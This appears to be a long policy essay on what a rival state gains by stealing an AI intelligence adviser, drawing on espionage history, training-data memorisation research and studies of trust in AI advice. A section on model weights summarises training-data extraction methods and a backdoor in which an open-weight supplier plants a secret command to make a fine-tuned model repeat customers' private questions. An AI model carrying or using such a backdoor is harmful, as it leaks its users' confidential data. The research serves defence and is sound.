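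Allies can receive feeds by agreement. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand share much of their intercepted communications under arrangements that grew out of a 1946 agreement between Washington and London. Unlike a thief, an ally can ask what a report means or request new collection. But the supplier can stop sharing, as the United States did with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. Sharing also gives spies more places to look. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) gives the example of Kim Philby, a Soviet agent who served as Britain's intelligence liaison in Washington and saw what both countries' services believed.

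### Do a model's weights contain the secrets it learned from?

An agency can give a model secret information by keeping the files in a separate store for the scaffolding to search, or by *fine-tuning* the model, which means training it further on the files. Fine-tuning may help the model learn the agency's vocabulary and style of reasoning, but the model may also memorise parts of the files. If it does, anyone who steals the weights also steals some of the data.

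Models memorise portions of their training data but "far from all" of it, according to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). To find out which portions, Ustaomeroglu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TRAP*, split a collection of records in half, trained one model on each half, and compared how likely each model was to produce a given detail. Suppose the model trained on a particular report gives an agent's code name a probability of 20 per cent at the right place in the report, and the model not trained on it gives 0.1 per cent. The code name's score is the difference between the logarithms, ln 0.2 − ln 0.001, or about 5.3. Anything both models could have learned from their own halves, such as the usual layout of a report, largely cancels out.

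Models memorised more when trained for longer, on fewer records or on harder tasks. Stopping the training early removed much of this memorisation. It helped least with rare, unpredictable details in otherwise ordinary text, and the name of a secret source in a routine report is a detail of that kind.

How much a thief could recover depends on the data and the method. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned models on 26,306 German hospital reports. They then tried to extract patients' names by giving each model the words just before a name in the original report. One small model, with a billion weights, completed only one name correctly, no more than before fine-tuning. When the researchers added the first letter of each name, the number of correct completions rose from 25 to 91, but both totals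 covered only 15 different names.

The models more often produced a name from somewhere else in the hospital's files. For a model with 3 billion weights, the number of these matches rose from 945 before fine-tuning to 4,803 afterwards. The 945 were presumably common names that the model guessed, so a thief would find it hard to tell a memorized name from a guess. But an unreliable list of possible informants might still be useful to a counterintelligence service, which could investigate everyone on it.

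Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered much more by comparing a fine-tuned model with the original. They gave the model an almost empty prompt, such as "The", and at each step boosted the words that fine-tuning had made more likely. In their standard setting, a word's score is the square of its probability in the fine-tuned model divided by its probability in the original. A code name whose probability rises from 0.1 to 10 per cent scores 10, while an ordinary word that stays at 40 per cent scores 0.4. The method therefore favours the code name, although the fine-tuned model alone would produce the ordinary word four times as often.

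The researchers tested the method on 20 fine-tuned models with up to about 32 billion weights. In 16 cases it recovered at least two specific details, such as drug names or vote counts, without any prior knowledge of the subject. It took 17 seconds on average. The test was easier than a real theft because the developers had trained each model on documents about one small set of invented facts. An intelligence archive covers thousands of subjects and may mention a source only once. But a thief who steals a fine-tuned version of an open-weight model can download the original to compare it with.

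Open-weight models carry another risk if the supplier is hostile. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, showed that a supplier can train a model to repeat questions from its training data on a secret command, then publish it. After a customer fine-tunes the model on private questions and answers, the same command makes it repeat the customer's questions. The researchers recovered up to 76.3 per cent of 5,000 questions word for word, and up to 94.9 per cent when they knew how the questions began.

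This matters to any government that builds on China's leading open-weight models. A supplier could not send the command to a model on another state's classified network, but it could use the command on stolen weights. The attack exploits a common default setting that trains the model to predict the questions as well as the answers. An agency could turn this setting off, but not if it trained the model on plain intelligence reports, because that training consists entirely of predicting the text. Zhang and colleagues did not test reports of that kind.

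A thief with the weights can also train the model further to make it reveal more of the data it memorized. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles from its earlier training. *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility* (2026) notes that deleting names from the files before training is only a partial defence, because attackers can often reconstruct the names from context.

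Better training methods may help more. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues penalised a model whenever it became much more confident about a detail than a second copy trained on the other half of the records. This brought memorisation close to the level of a model that had never seen the data, with little loss of performance, on models with up to 8 billion weights. Differential privacy, an older method that adds noise during training to limit the influence of any one record, worked less well in their tests, losing most of the benefit of fine-tuning. In the hospital study, differential privacy cut one measure of leakage by more than 60 per cent, but results varied widely between training runs.

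For now, a thief would learn far more from the archive than from a model trained on it. The thief could extract only fragments of the archive from the model's weights, and some of those would be false. But one true fragment could expose a human source, so an agency has good reason to keep its most sensitive files out of the training data.

### Document stores, memories and logs

If the files are stored separately from the model's weights, a thief who takes only the weights gets none of them. But the store becomes a better target, because it brings together files that used to be spread across different offices and databases. Agencies still have strong reasons to combine them. In Iraq in 2007, the US National Security Agency merged intercepts with satellite images and reports from raids. Grossman and Goldman write that this cut the time needed to get information to soldiers from days or weeks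 to hours or even minutes.

Walker's difficulties show how much a searchable store could help a spy. Hundreds of messages crossed his desk during a watch, and he estimated that photographing just 20 of them each time would take more than 100 rolls of film over six months. A spy with access to an AI system could ask it which sources report on a particular ministry and copy a one-page answer. The system can refuse to show users documents they lack clearance for, but this restriction is harder to enforce once the system has combined several documents in a summary, or saved what it learned in a memory it uses to answer other users.

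Chat logs add to the problem because they contain the system's answers and whatever officials paste into their questions. Secrets in the logs can also end up in the model's weights. *Practical Secrets Extraction against Black-box LLMs* (2026) warns that platforms and AI agents may collect users' prompts and records of their work, which developers later use for training. An agency could expose its own secrets in the same way by fine-tuning its model on old conversations.

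If an agency deleted the logs, counterintelligence officers could not review which AI agents used which data and which reports those agents helped to write, as Graves wants them to. Investigators in the OPM case lacked detailed records, so they could not reconstruct what the intruders did for much of the time they were inside. An agency could store the logs separately from the documents and delete the text of old conversations sooner than the record of who opened what.

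### Reading the advice instead

A rival may not need the model or the data if it can read the advice. Suppose two states are negotiating over a disputed border region, and one leader's AI adviser recommends accepting any offer above 40 per cent of the land. If the other state reads that advice, it can offer 41 per cent. The better the adviser is, the more the rival can rely on the 40 per cent figure.

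This would also be true of an adviser that outperformed every human strategist. The adviser might work out the rival's best options in a memo so that its owner could prepare for them, and a rival who read the memo could then choose one. The rival would still lack an adviser of its own, and would see answers only to the questions the other leader asked. But reading the advice can reduce the owner's advantage, both by improving the rival's choices and by making the owner's less effective.

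Advice is also much easier to smuggle out than a model. A page of text takes up about 3 kilobytes, so limits on outgoing data would not stop a memo. A one-terabyte model is more than 300 million times larger. A spy does not have to get near the AI system either, because the memo also passes through the leader's office and perhaps an ally's.

However, a thief who reads the advice also depends on a continuing supply, which the owner can cut off or corrupt with false memos. Smith suggested sending the most sensitive naval messages by officer courier rather than by radio, and a government could send its adviser's memos the same way. That would stop an eavesdropper but not a disloyal courier. Walker had courier status himself and used it to smuggle documents out of his headquarters.

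## Why are trained staff and working institutions hard to copy?

Trained staff and working institutions are hard to copy because most of what makes them useful is not in any file. A rival has to train its own people and build its own routines, which takes time even for a rich state, though it is hard to say how much. In past cases of espionage, thieves who took designs often needed years to use them. But a stolen model already works, so a rival could start using it at once.

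### Which parts of integration are files?

Some of a system's institutional integration is stored in files that a spy could copy onto a drive. Prompts contain the model's instructions for writing an assessment. *Connectors* are small programs that log in to a particular database and turn the model's request into a query. Workflow code sets the order of the steps, so that a draft about mobilisation goes to the military desk before it goes to the leader's office. New staff learn to use the system from manuals.

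The rest consists of arrangements between people and offices. A security officer has approved the system for a secret network. The agency that owns the satellite images has agreed to let the system search them. One official briefs the leader each morning, and an analyst usually calls a colleague when two reports look suspiciously alike. The government may record some of this, for instance in a list of who may open which database, but copying the list doesn't give a thief access to the databases.

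Most of the files are of little use without these arrangements:

| File | What it needs in order to work |
|---|---|
| Prompts | A model that responds to them in the same way |
| Connectors | The owner's databases, and permission to search them |
| Workflow code | Officials who carry out the checks that it calls for |
| Manuals | Colleagues who know where the manual is wrong or out of date |

Suppose a rival steals the connector that searches railway data in the mobilisation example. The connector is written for the owner's database and its labels for depots, dates and wagons. The rival's engineers could probably rewrite it for their own railway data within days. But if another agency holds that data and does not want to share it, having the connector will not make the agency do so.

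The files are more useful to a rival that has also stolen the model, because developers adjust their prompts by trial and error to suit a particular model. The files also help spies plan further thefts. The intruders who took the US personnel records began by copying technical documents about the computer systems. Spies could similarly learn from a set of connectors which databases exist and how to query them.

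### Why can't a rich state train people faster?

Much of what experienced staff know is tacit knowledge, learned by practice. In *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, the sociologists Mackenzie and Spinardi (1995) give the example of riding a bicycle, which nobody teaches a child with a long list of instructions. They argue that science and engineering depend on the same kind of skill. Even an experienced scientist may need face-to-face teaching, or a long period of trial and error, to repeat another laboratory's procedure. Explicit knowledge, by contrast, can be "stored, copied and transferred by impersonal means" (their definition, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*).

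An analyst can write down that the model treats every spring military exercise as a prelude to war, but will find it harder to write down why an unfamiliar draft seems wrong.

Good software does not necessarily remove the need for this skill. In the 1990s, American nuclear weapons designers ran simulation programs of up to a million lines on the world's most powerful supercomputers. They insisted in interviews with Mackenzie and Spinardi that the programs did not replace human judgement. The country had only a few dozen fully experienced designers, and a spy who copied the programs would not have acquired their judgement. However, the designers had an interest in believing they were irreplaceable. Their programs also could not explain or criticise their own results, whereas an AI model can try to.

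*Asset Stock Accumulation and Sustainability of Competitive Advantage* (Dierickx and Cool, 1989) explains why a competitor cannot simply buy such skills. It compares them to the water in a bathtub. A firm can open the tap further at any moment by spending more, but the level rises only gradually, and some water always leaks out as knowledge goes out of date. Reputation, customers' trust and skills specific to one firm all build up this way.

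Spending faster also tends to be less efficient, which Dierickx and Cool call *time compression diseconomies*. They illustrate this with a British lord whose American visitor asks how to grow such a gorgeous lawn. The lord lists good soil, seed, watering and mowing, all of which the visitor can easily buy, and then adds, "just keep it up for five centuries". They also cite studies of research spending that found crash programmes usually achieve less than programmes that spend the money over a longer period.

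A state that rushes training could have to spend more to reach the same level of skill. Suppose, as an invented example, that each year of training adds skill in proportion to the square root of that year's spending. A state that spends $10 million a year for four years gains 4 × √10, or about 12.6 units of skill. If it spends the same $40 million over two years, it gains only 2 × √20, or about 8.9 units. To gain 12.6 units in two years, it would have to spend $40 million a year, for a total of $80 million.

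On these assumptions, a rich state can still spend money to learn faster. But money can't speed up all of the learning, because analysts have to wait for a real crisis to see how a model handles one. They can rehearse on past crises, but the model's training data may include accounts of how those ended.

Dierickx and Cool give further reasons why skills are hard to imitate. One skill may depend on another, so a state with few good database engineers will also find it hard to train analysts on live data. The owner may not know which of its habits produce the good results, in which case a spy cannot know what to copy. But skills also fade without practice. If the AI system drafts every assessment, junior analysts get less practice, and the state's lead in skilled staff could shrink without any theft.

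A competitor can also find a substitute for the asset instead of imitating it. Canon could not easily match Xerox's extensive network for servicing copiers, but it designed copiers that needed less service, and the network lost much of its value. Similarly, a state with few good analysts might look for a model that needs fewer of them.

### How much did stolen bomb designs save?

The atomic bomb is a well-documented test, because both the Soviet Union and Britain set out to copy the American design. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at the Los Alamos bomb laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a description and detailed diagram of the bomb the United States would drop on Nagasaki. Yuli Khariton, who led the Soviet design team, received the papers later that year. His team had already begun its own design but decided it would be safer to copy the American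 one.

The Soviet copy of the American atomic bomb took four years, slightly longer than the original, according to a chapter by MacKenzie and Spinardi in *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996). Khariton recalled that Soviet scientists and engineers had to do "all the same calculations and experiments". An official questioned his first request for 70 people, but he ended up needing many times that number. The engineering caused more trouble than the physics. The team had to learn how to cast large, uniform blocks of explosive and set them all off at the same instant.

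The four years reflect more than missing skill, because the Soviet Union also had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war. The stolen papers saved some work by giving the team the confidence to pursue fewer alternatives at once. The Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies* goes further, saying that espionage made the Soviet bomb "much faster and much cheaper". The two accounts are compatible because MacKenzie compares the Soviet copy with the American original, while the foundation compares it with what the Soviets could have done unaided.

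Unlike the Soviet team, Britain had more than 20 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. They had to leave their written records behind, but they compiled a working manual from memory and hoped it would spare them most of the work the Americans had done. The British bomb still took five years, from 1947 to 1952. France took about the same time, from 1955 to 1960, although MacKenzie found no evidence that it copied anyone's design. But France started later, when more information was public, so the comparison does not prove that the British veterans' knowledge was worthless.

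The veterans could list the bomb's components and explain how it worked, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not dissolve or react with. The British never found a way to cast the explosive blocks in exactly the right shape, so they filled the gaps with adhesive tape. They also changed the design, partly because they thought it unsafe to take off with a fully assembled bomb. An early plan for a British atomic research establishment, covering both reactors and weapons, called for fewer than 400 staff. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, over 1,000 of whom worked on the weapon.

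The British delay was partly due to other government organisations, which had different priorities and were slow to release skilled staff. A state that stole an AI adviser could have the same problem if its ministries did not want to give up their best analysts or open their databases.

Even full access to the files did not guarantee success. The United States founded a second weapons laboratory, Livermore, in 1952 and let its cleared staff read what Los Alamos had written. Livermore deliberately tried new designs, and its first two bombs failed in 1953, the first so badly that it left its tower standing. Because the designs were new, these failures are weak evidence of how hard it is to copy an old one.

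Other facts count against the importance of tacit knowledge. As far as MacKenzie could establish, every foreign programme succeeded with its first test, even those that had no contact with experienced designers. A lack of tacit knowledge made these countries' work slower and more expensive, but it did not stop them.

### Who gains most from stolen knowledge?

The Stasi, the East German secret police, kept a database of the scientific and technical information that its informants sent from the West, and the database survived the fall of the Berlin Wall. Glitz and Meyersson (2020), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, used it to test whether spying in the 1970s and 1980s helped industry across the East German economy catch up with West Germany.

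The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) describes a study of 151,627 items of Stasi information covering 16 sectors. The researchers sorted the items by industry, using the keywords the Stasi had attached to each one. If spying worked, East German industries that received more information should later have gained more ground on their West German counterparts.

An industry might have attracted more spies because it was already growing, which would make spying look more useful than it was. In an earlier version of the paper, Glitz and Meyersson (2017) allowed for each sector's research activity and its initial distance from the West. They also studied cases where informants suddenly stopped reporting, and again found that stolen information raised productivity. As a further check, they found that Stasi spying had no effect on the gap between West Germany and other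 developed economies.

The published study estimates that East German productivity relative to West Germany would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. This means espionage made it about 15 per cent higher, a gain the American Economic Association values at roughly 10 billion euros a year.

The theft helped, but East Germany remained far behind. The 2017 version put the 1989 productivity gap in electronics at 416 per cent and estimated that it would have been 562 per cent without spying. The gains came mainly from a few high-quality items and were largest in sectors already close to the West German level, presumably because engineers who nearly knew how to make something could do more with a stolen document. For the same reason, a state with strong AI researchers and experienced analysts would probably gain more from a stolen adviser than a state with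 neither. China has many strong AI researchers, so it would be unwise to assume that it could not use what it took.

Glitz and Meyersson found that East German industries that received more stolen information did less research of their own. A state that relied on stolen AI advisers might likewise neglect to train people who could build or check them.

Modern weapons may be harder to copy than the products that interested the Stasi. Before the First World War, Imperial Germany built a battleship comparable to Britain's *Dreadnought*, but a century later China struggled to match American jet fighters. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2018) attributes the difference to an exponential increase in complexity, and argues that imitation no longer saves time or money. The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) points to weaknesses in Chinese engines, stealth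 and aerospace software, and notes that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable in a single-engine fighter.

Small faults add up quickly in a complex machine. If a machine has 1,000 essential parts and each works 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them work at once only about 37 per cent of the time. An AI advisory system also has many parts, but it tolerates faults better than a jet does. If one connector fails, the advice may be worse, but the rest of the system can keep working.

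China's difficulties were not permanent either. The Diplomat describes the J-15 fighter as plagued by problems. *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025) mentions that an engineer who helped develop the J-15 also worked on the newer J-35.

### What if the thief has a finished machine?

The thieves in these cases mostly took information that their countries still had to turn into something usable. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product. With suitable computers, the thief can use the model on the first day and run as many copies as the computers allow. Copying a file requires no factory, so the thief faces none of the problems Soviet engineers had with explosives.

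The weights also contain skill that nobody wrote down as rules. A model learns how to weigh conflicting reports from a huge number of examples, much as an analyst does. If an agency trains its model further on its analysts' corrections, some of their tacit knowledge ends up in the weights, where a spy can copy it. A future AI adviser that outperformed every human strategist would contain even more of the skill that staff now have. A rival that stole it would need fewer analysts to check the AI's reasoning, but would still need its own ministries' data and officials able to act on the advice.

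A closer parallel is therefore the B-29, the most advanced American bomber of the Second World War. In 1944, three made emergency landings in the Soviet Union, which kept them. Soviet test pilots had only a few weeks to study the first, nicknamed *Ramp Tramp*. They relabeled the switches using an English dictionary and flew it in January 1945, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Made in the U.S.S.R.* *Ramp Tramp* remained in use for almost a decade.

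Stalin also wanted a fleet, and in June 1945 he ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one apart, analysed about 105,000 parts and made 40,000 detailed drawings. More than 900 factories and institutes took part. Soviet mills could not produce aluminium sheet in the American thickness of a sixteenth of an inch, so the engineers had to work out how thick each metric panel should be. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Carbon Copy Bomber* (2009) says that the Soviet air force had more than 270 by 1950.

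A rival with stolen weights would skip those two years, because it would be in the same position as the pilots who flew *Ramp Tramp*. The case therefore supports the objection that the bomb makers' difficulties have little to do with AI models. Skilled people with a working example can achieve a great deal in a short time.

But the aircraft alone did not give the Soviets a useful bomber force. They assigned the B-29 *Ramp Tramp* to the regiment whose pilots had the most experience with American aircraft and already flew 32 other American bombers. The Tu-4 became fully operational only in 1948 and 1949, after crews and engineers had dealt with overheating engines, runaway propellers and landing gear that failed to extend. Some of these faults came from the Soviet engines and parts, so a perfect copy would have had fewer of them. But the original B-29 also overheated, and a stolen AI model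 would likewise come with the original's weaknesses.

Copying the B-29 also helped the Soviet Union acquire the skills it lacked. Thousands of workers learned new trades, and the project modernised the aircraft industry from design bureaus to parts suppliers. A rival that used a stolen adviser every day could likewise start training its analysts on the day of the theft. It could get some benefit from the model before its institutions were complete, and using the model would help it build them.

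Jets soon made the copied bomber, the Tu-4, obsolete. The Soviets recognised this when the United States lost B-29s in the Korean War, and by 1954 they were dismantling their Tu-4s. The workers' new skills remained useful for later aircraft.

### What did China's military have to build around free models?

China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), have had free access to capable models for several years. Their experience shows what work remains when a state does not have to steal or train the model. Most public evidence about it comes from purchasing notices, patents and articles by military researchers.

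Researchers from the PLA's Academy of Military Science and civilian universities adapted Meta's Llama into an intelligence model, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a report from the security company Recorded Future. In a 2024 study, the researchers claimed that the model could support intelligence analysis and command decisions. They also concluded that they needed a specialised version because existing models invented facts too often for direct use on open-source intelligence.

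Data was another obstacle. In 2023 other researchers at the academy complained that there were too few texts to train a model for intelligence about defence technology, and that state secrets were difficult to use for this purpose. The PLA's official newspaper warned in 2024 that large models cannot replace up-to-date intelligence. In December 2024 a Chinese defence institute applied for a patent on training a military model with human sources, intercepts, satellite imagery and other intelligence. The application does not show that any agency had agreed to supply the data.

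The PLA quickly sought to use DeepSeek's strong open-weight model after its release in early 2025. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* reports that by March a military unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber training system that would "achieve intelligent integration with DeepSeek and other large models". Cheung and Lau found dozens of purchasing documents for DeepSeek-based tools from the six months to October 2025. Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from that year, according to The Jerusalem Post.

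Private companies won most of the contracts that Cheung and Lau examined. One of the largest went to 100 Trust, whose systems run mainly on Huawei's processors. The company has permission to work on classified projects, which most software companies would need time to obtain. The wider market is very fragmented. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, counted 2,857 military AI contract awards in 2023 and 2024, won by 1,560 organisations.

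For *China’s Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) collected more than 9,000 of the PLA's AI-related purchase requests from 2023 and 2024 and closely read a large subset. Some were for help with strategic decisions, including software that would follow the news and predict "the future direction" of certain kinds of events. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests that the PLA was building prototypes.

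Even with a free model, the PLA therefore still had to adapt it to military subjects, obtain data, buy approved hardware and connect the parts. Much of this work produces files. Contractors seem able to do it within months, and AI agents could speed it up further.

Testing and acceptance took longer. Chinese military researchers reported that DeepSeek's smaller V3 model sometimes gave unstable or risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Others criticised tests for using too few examples. Supporters of DeepSeek said the military still had to verify its claimed benefits. In October 2025 Cheung and Lau described the PLA's adoption as "nascent", although DeepSeek's strong model had been free for most of the year.

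This evidence is limited because unclassified notices show what the PLA asked for but not how well it worked, and the most important systems are probably secret. Haver warns that companies selling such tools have reasons to exaggerate their quality. The delays may also reflect the weaknesses of models from 2024 and 2025 as much as the difficulty of changing an army. Better models could fix some of the problems the researchers complained about, such as invented facts, but they would not by themselves give one department the right to read another's secrets.

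Probasco and colleagues write that the PLA also sees decision-support systems as a way to compensate for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. Canon used the same strategy against Xerox. If it works for the PLA, the American lead in experienced staff will lose some of its value even if China never matches it. But someone still has to notice when a system is wrong, and a weak officer corps may be bad at that.

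Politics could make the problem worse. Haver points out that a model developed to fit Communist Party ideology, or trained on ideologically biased reports, could make Chinese intelligence less objective. A stolen American model would not have had that training, but the officials using it might prefer agreeable answers and could change its prompts or retrain it until it produced them.

### What could a defecting expert take along?

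An expert who defects can pass on some of the tacit knowledge that spies cannot copy from a drive by watching new colleagues work and correcting their mistakes. An analyst, for example, could show them which questions the model handles badly, which prompts have failed before and what an unreliable draft looks like.

A defecting analyst's knowledge would help a rival most if the rival had also stolen the model. An analyst who knows that the model overreacts to military exercises can help a rival that runs the same model, but may mislead one whose model has the opposite fault. A state that suspects both a theft and a defection therefore has more to worry about than if it suspected only one.

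But each person knows only part of the system. The British veterans of Los Alamos had worked in many of its divisions, yet as a group they still lacked essential skills. In an advisory system, an analyst may know the model's mistakes but not how the connectors work, while the engineer who wrote the connectors may never have seen a briefing. The official who talks to the leader every morning may know little about the model's mistakes or the connectors. A rival could recruit several of these people, but each attempt would increase the risk of discovery.

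An expert's knowledge also goes out of date. Fuchs told the Soviets what he knew about the hydrogen bomb as well as the atomic bomb. Within months of President Truman's decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, American scientists found that nearly every important assumption known to Fuchs was wrong, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). The physicist Hans Bethe wrote that a Soviet programme based on Fuchs's information "must have led to the same failure". The working design came from ideas that arose long after Fuchs left Los Alamos. An analyst's feel for a model similarly goes out of date once the owner replaces the model.

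A spy who stays in the job can keep up with such changes. Glitz and Meyersson note in their 2017 version that the Stasi's informants in the West were often middle-ranking employees, including engineers. A rival might recruit an ordinary analyst who works with the advisory system or a contractor who maintains its software. The recruit could explain why the staff rejected a draft, or report that the staff had stopped trusting the model on some subject. But unlike a defector, a spy in place cannot sit beside the rival's analysts and teach them.

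A defector's new employer may suspect a trap. An analyst's skill lies in judging secret reports, and a cautious security service would not want to show its own secrets to someone who has just betrayed another state's. Without access to real cases, the defector could explain how the old system worked but would have little chance to help run the new one.

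## Can a rival copy the trust that leaders place in the system?

A rival cannot copy a leader's trust in an AI adviser, because that trust comes from the leader's own experience with the adviser. But the rival can copy some of the evidence behind the trust, such as the adviser's track record, and can run its own tests on a stolen model. Current models are weak on some kinds of question, so a leader gets the most from them by knowing when to overrule them. If a future adviser were better than people on every kind of question, a rival leader would mainly need to be willing to follow it.

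### What does misplaced trust cost?

A leader can trust an adviser completely without having calibrated trust, which is trust that matches the adviser's record. Suppose a leader faces 100 decisions and would get 65 per cent of them right alone, whatever the subject. An AI adviser is right 90 per cent of the time on 80 of the decisions, but only 40 per cent of the time on the other 20, which depend on the private intentions of foreign leaders.

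| What the leader does | Right decisions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Ignores the adviser | 65 |
| Always follows the adviser | 80 |
| Follows it except on the 20 decisions where it is weak | 85 |

A rival that stole this model and always followed it would get 80 decisions right, only five fewer than an owner who knew its weak spot. The theft would gain the rival nothing if it ignored the model. If a better model were right 70 per cent of the time on the 20 hard decisions, the rival and the owner would both do best to always follow it, and knowing its weak spot would no longer help the owner.

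Armed forces have rejected automated systems that were right and relied on ones that were wrong. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. In 2003 American Patriot missile crews relied on their system when it was wrong, and three people died in two accidents. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) attributes these accidents to an error in an automated aid and an established practice of leaving the system on its automated settings.

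Leaders can ignore human advisers too. Before the 1973 Yom Kippur War, Israel had many reports of Egyptian and Syrian preparations. Graves recounts that Israeli intelligence discounted them because it assumed that Egypt would not attack without air superiority and that Syria would not attack alone. A leader who shared such an assumption could dismiss an AI system's warning just as easily.

### How well do officials judge advice from AI?

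The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security* (2026) argues that decision-makers' beliefs about AI matter as much as the model's abilities. Researchers who study these beliefs look for two errors. *Automation bias* is relying on a machine too much, and *algorithm aversion* is rejecting a machine's advice despite evidence that it is good.

Horowitz and Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from an AI system or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could change their answer. People with the least background in AI had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance was 25 per cent for people who knew somewhat more and 16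 per cent for those who knew the most. Horowitz and Kahn concluded that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But the advice was sometimes right, so changing an answer was not always a mistake.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had also attended university. On the easier aircraft, where people could check the advice for themselves, the cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In the trials where the advice was wrong, the rates were about 8 and 18 per cent, after adjustment for differences such as skill at the task.

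By the researchers' count, both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, but that figure probably exaggerates their distrust. The cadets' total of 516 trials is about what we would expect if it included every easy round with AI advice. In many of those rounds, the AI would have agreed with the cadet's first answer, so the cadet had nothing to change.

The cadets changed their answers more often when the adviser, human or AI, had "undergone extensive testing and training" (8.5 per cent of cases) than when it was still in testing (4.6 per cent). The public changed theirs at almost the same rate in both cases, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. Some of the difference between the groups may be due to timing, because the public took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Horowitz also told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was probably not typical of the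 American military.

Serving soldiers may be more suspicious of AI advice. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross built a replica of a real AI targeting system and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from the AI system, especially if many civilians might die. Shereshevsky's *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) reports that more detailed information closed this gap and that the team found no automation bias.

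A reader commenting on Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wondered whether the soldiers in the study had behaved differently because researchers were watching. The reader noted that the study mentions reports of Israeli operators approving targets from an AI system called Lavender in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reporting on this was probably wrong, and that the approvals reflected how much uncertainty Israeli commanders would accept.

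Senior officers also want some control over the system. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about imaginary AI systems in a major war. On a scale from 0 to 1, their average trust was 0.68 if people and the AI shared control and 0.59 if the AI acted alone. It was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. The survey measured how much officers said they would trust a system, not whether they would know when it was wrong.

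In crisis simulations by the political scientist Christopher Whyte, military and policy professionals hesitated, felt less certain and asked for more intelligence when an unfamiliar AI system was in charge. When the AI only assisted them, they behaved much as they would in an ordinary crisis, according to the VCU Wilder School, where Whyte teaches. Whyte doubts that exposure to the technology alone would remove this hesitation, because people are also unsure who is in command and who is morally responsible.

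None of these experiments tested heads of government, who have more at stake and more people around them to offer a second opinion. But officials seem to be poor judges of their own knowledge. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, assessed 2,000 national security officials, and Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) reports that they were consistently overconfident, whether civilian or military. An overconfident leader will overrule a good adviser too often, and the owner's leader could have this problem as easily as the thief's.

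### Do people make a good adviser worse?

People who can overrule a machine often do worse than the machine would alone, though in principle they should do at least as well. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that people with AI did better than people alone, but on average worse than whichever was better on its own, the person or the AI.

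The result depended on who was better to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both by about half a standard deviation. When the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by about the same amount. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from an earlier experiment:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% right | 55% | 69% |
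| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% right | 81% | 90% |

The researchers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at noticing when the AI is wrong. In the hotel task, people did little better than chance, so they sometimes replaced the AI's right answer with a wrong one.

*AutoAnalysis* (2026), by the same team, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone. Results tended to be better when people and AI did different parts of a task. The team used AI agents to find and combine the papers, and checked only small samples of the agents' work. Only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a test of the AI alone.

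Even if an adviser outperformed every human strategist, leaders who behaved like the participants in these experiments would lose some of its benefit by overruling it when it was right. A rival leader who stole the same adviser and followed it might then make better decisions than an experienced owner who kept overruling it. However, spotting fake hotel reviews is very different from deciding whether to go to war. A leader may also have good reasons unrelated to accuracy for overruling an adviser, such as when it recommends something the country would find immoral.

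### How long does it take to recognise a good adviser?

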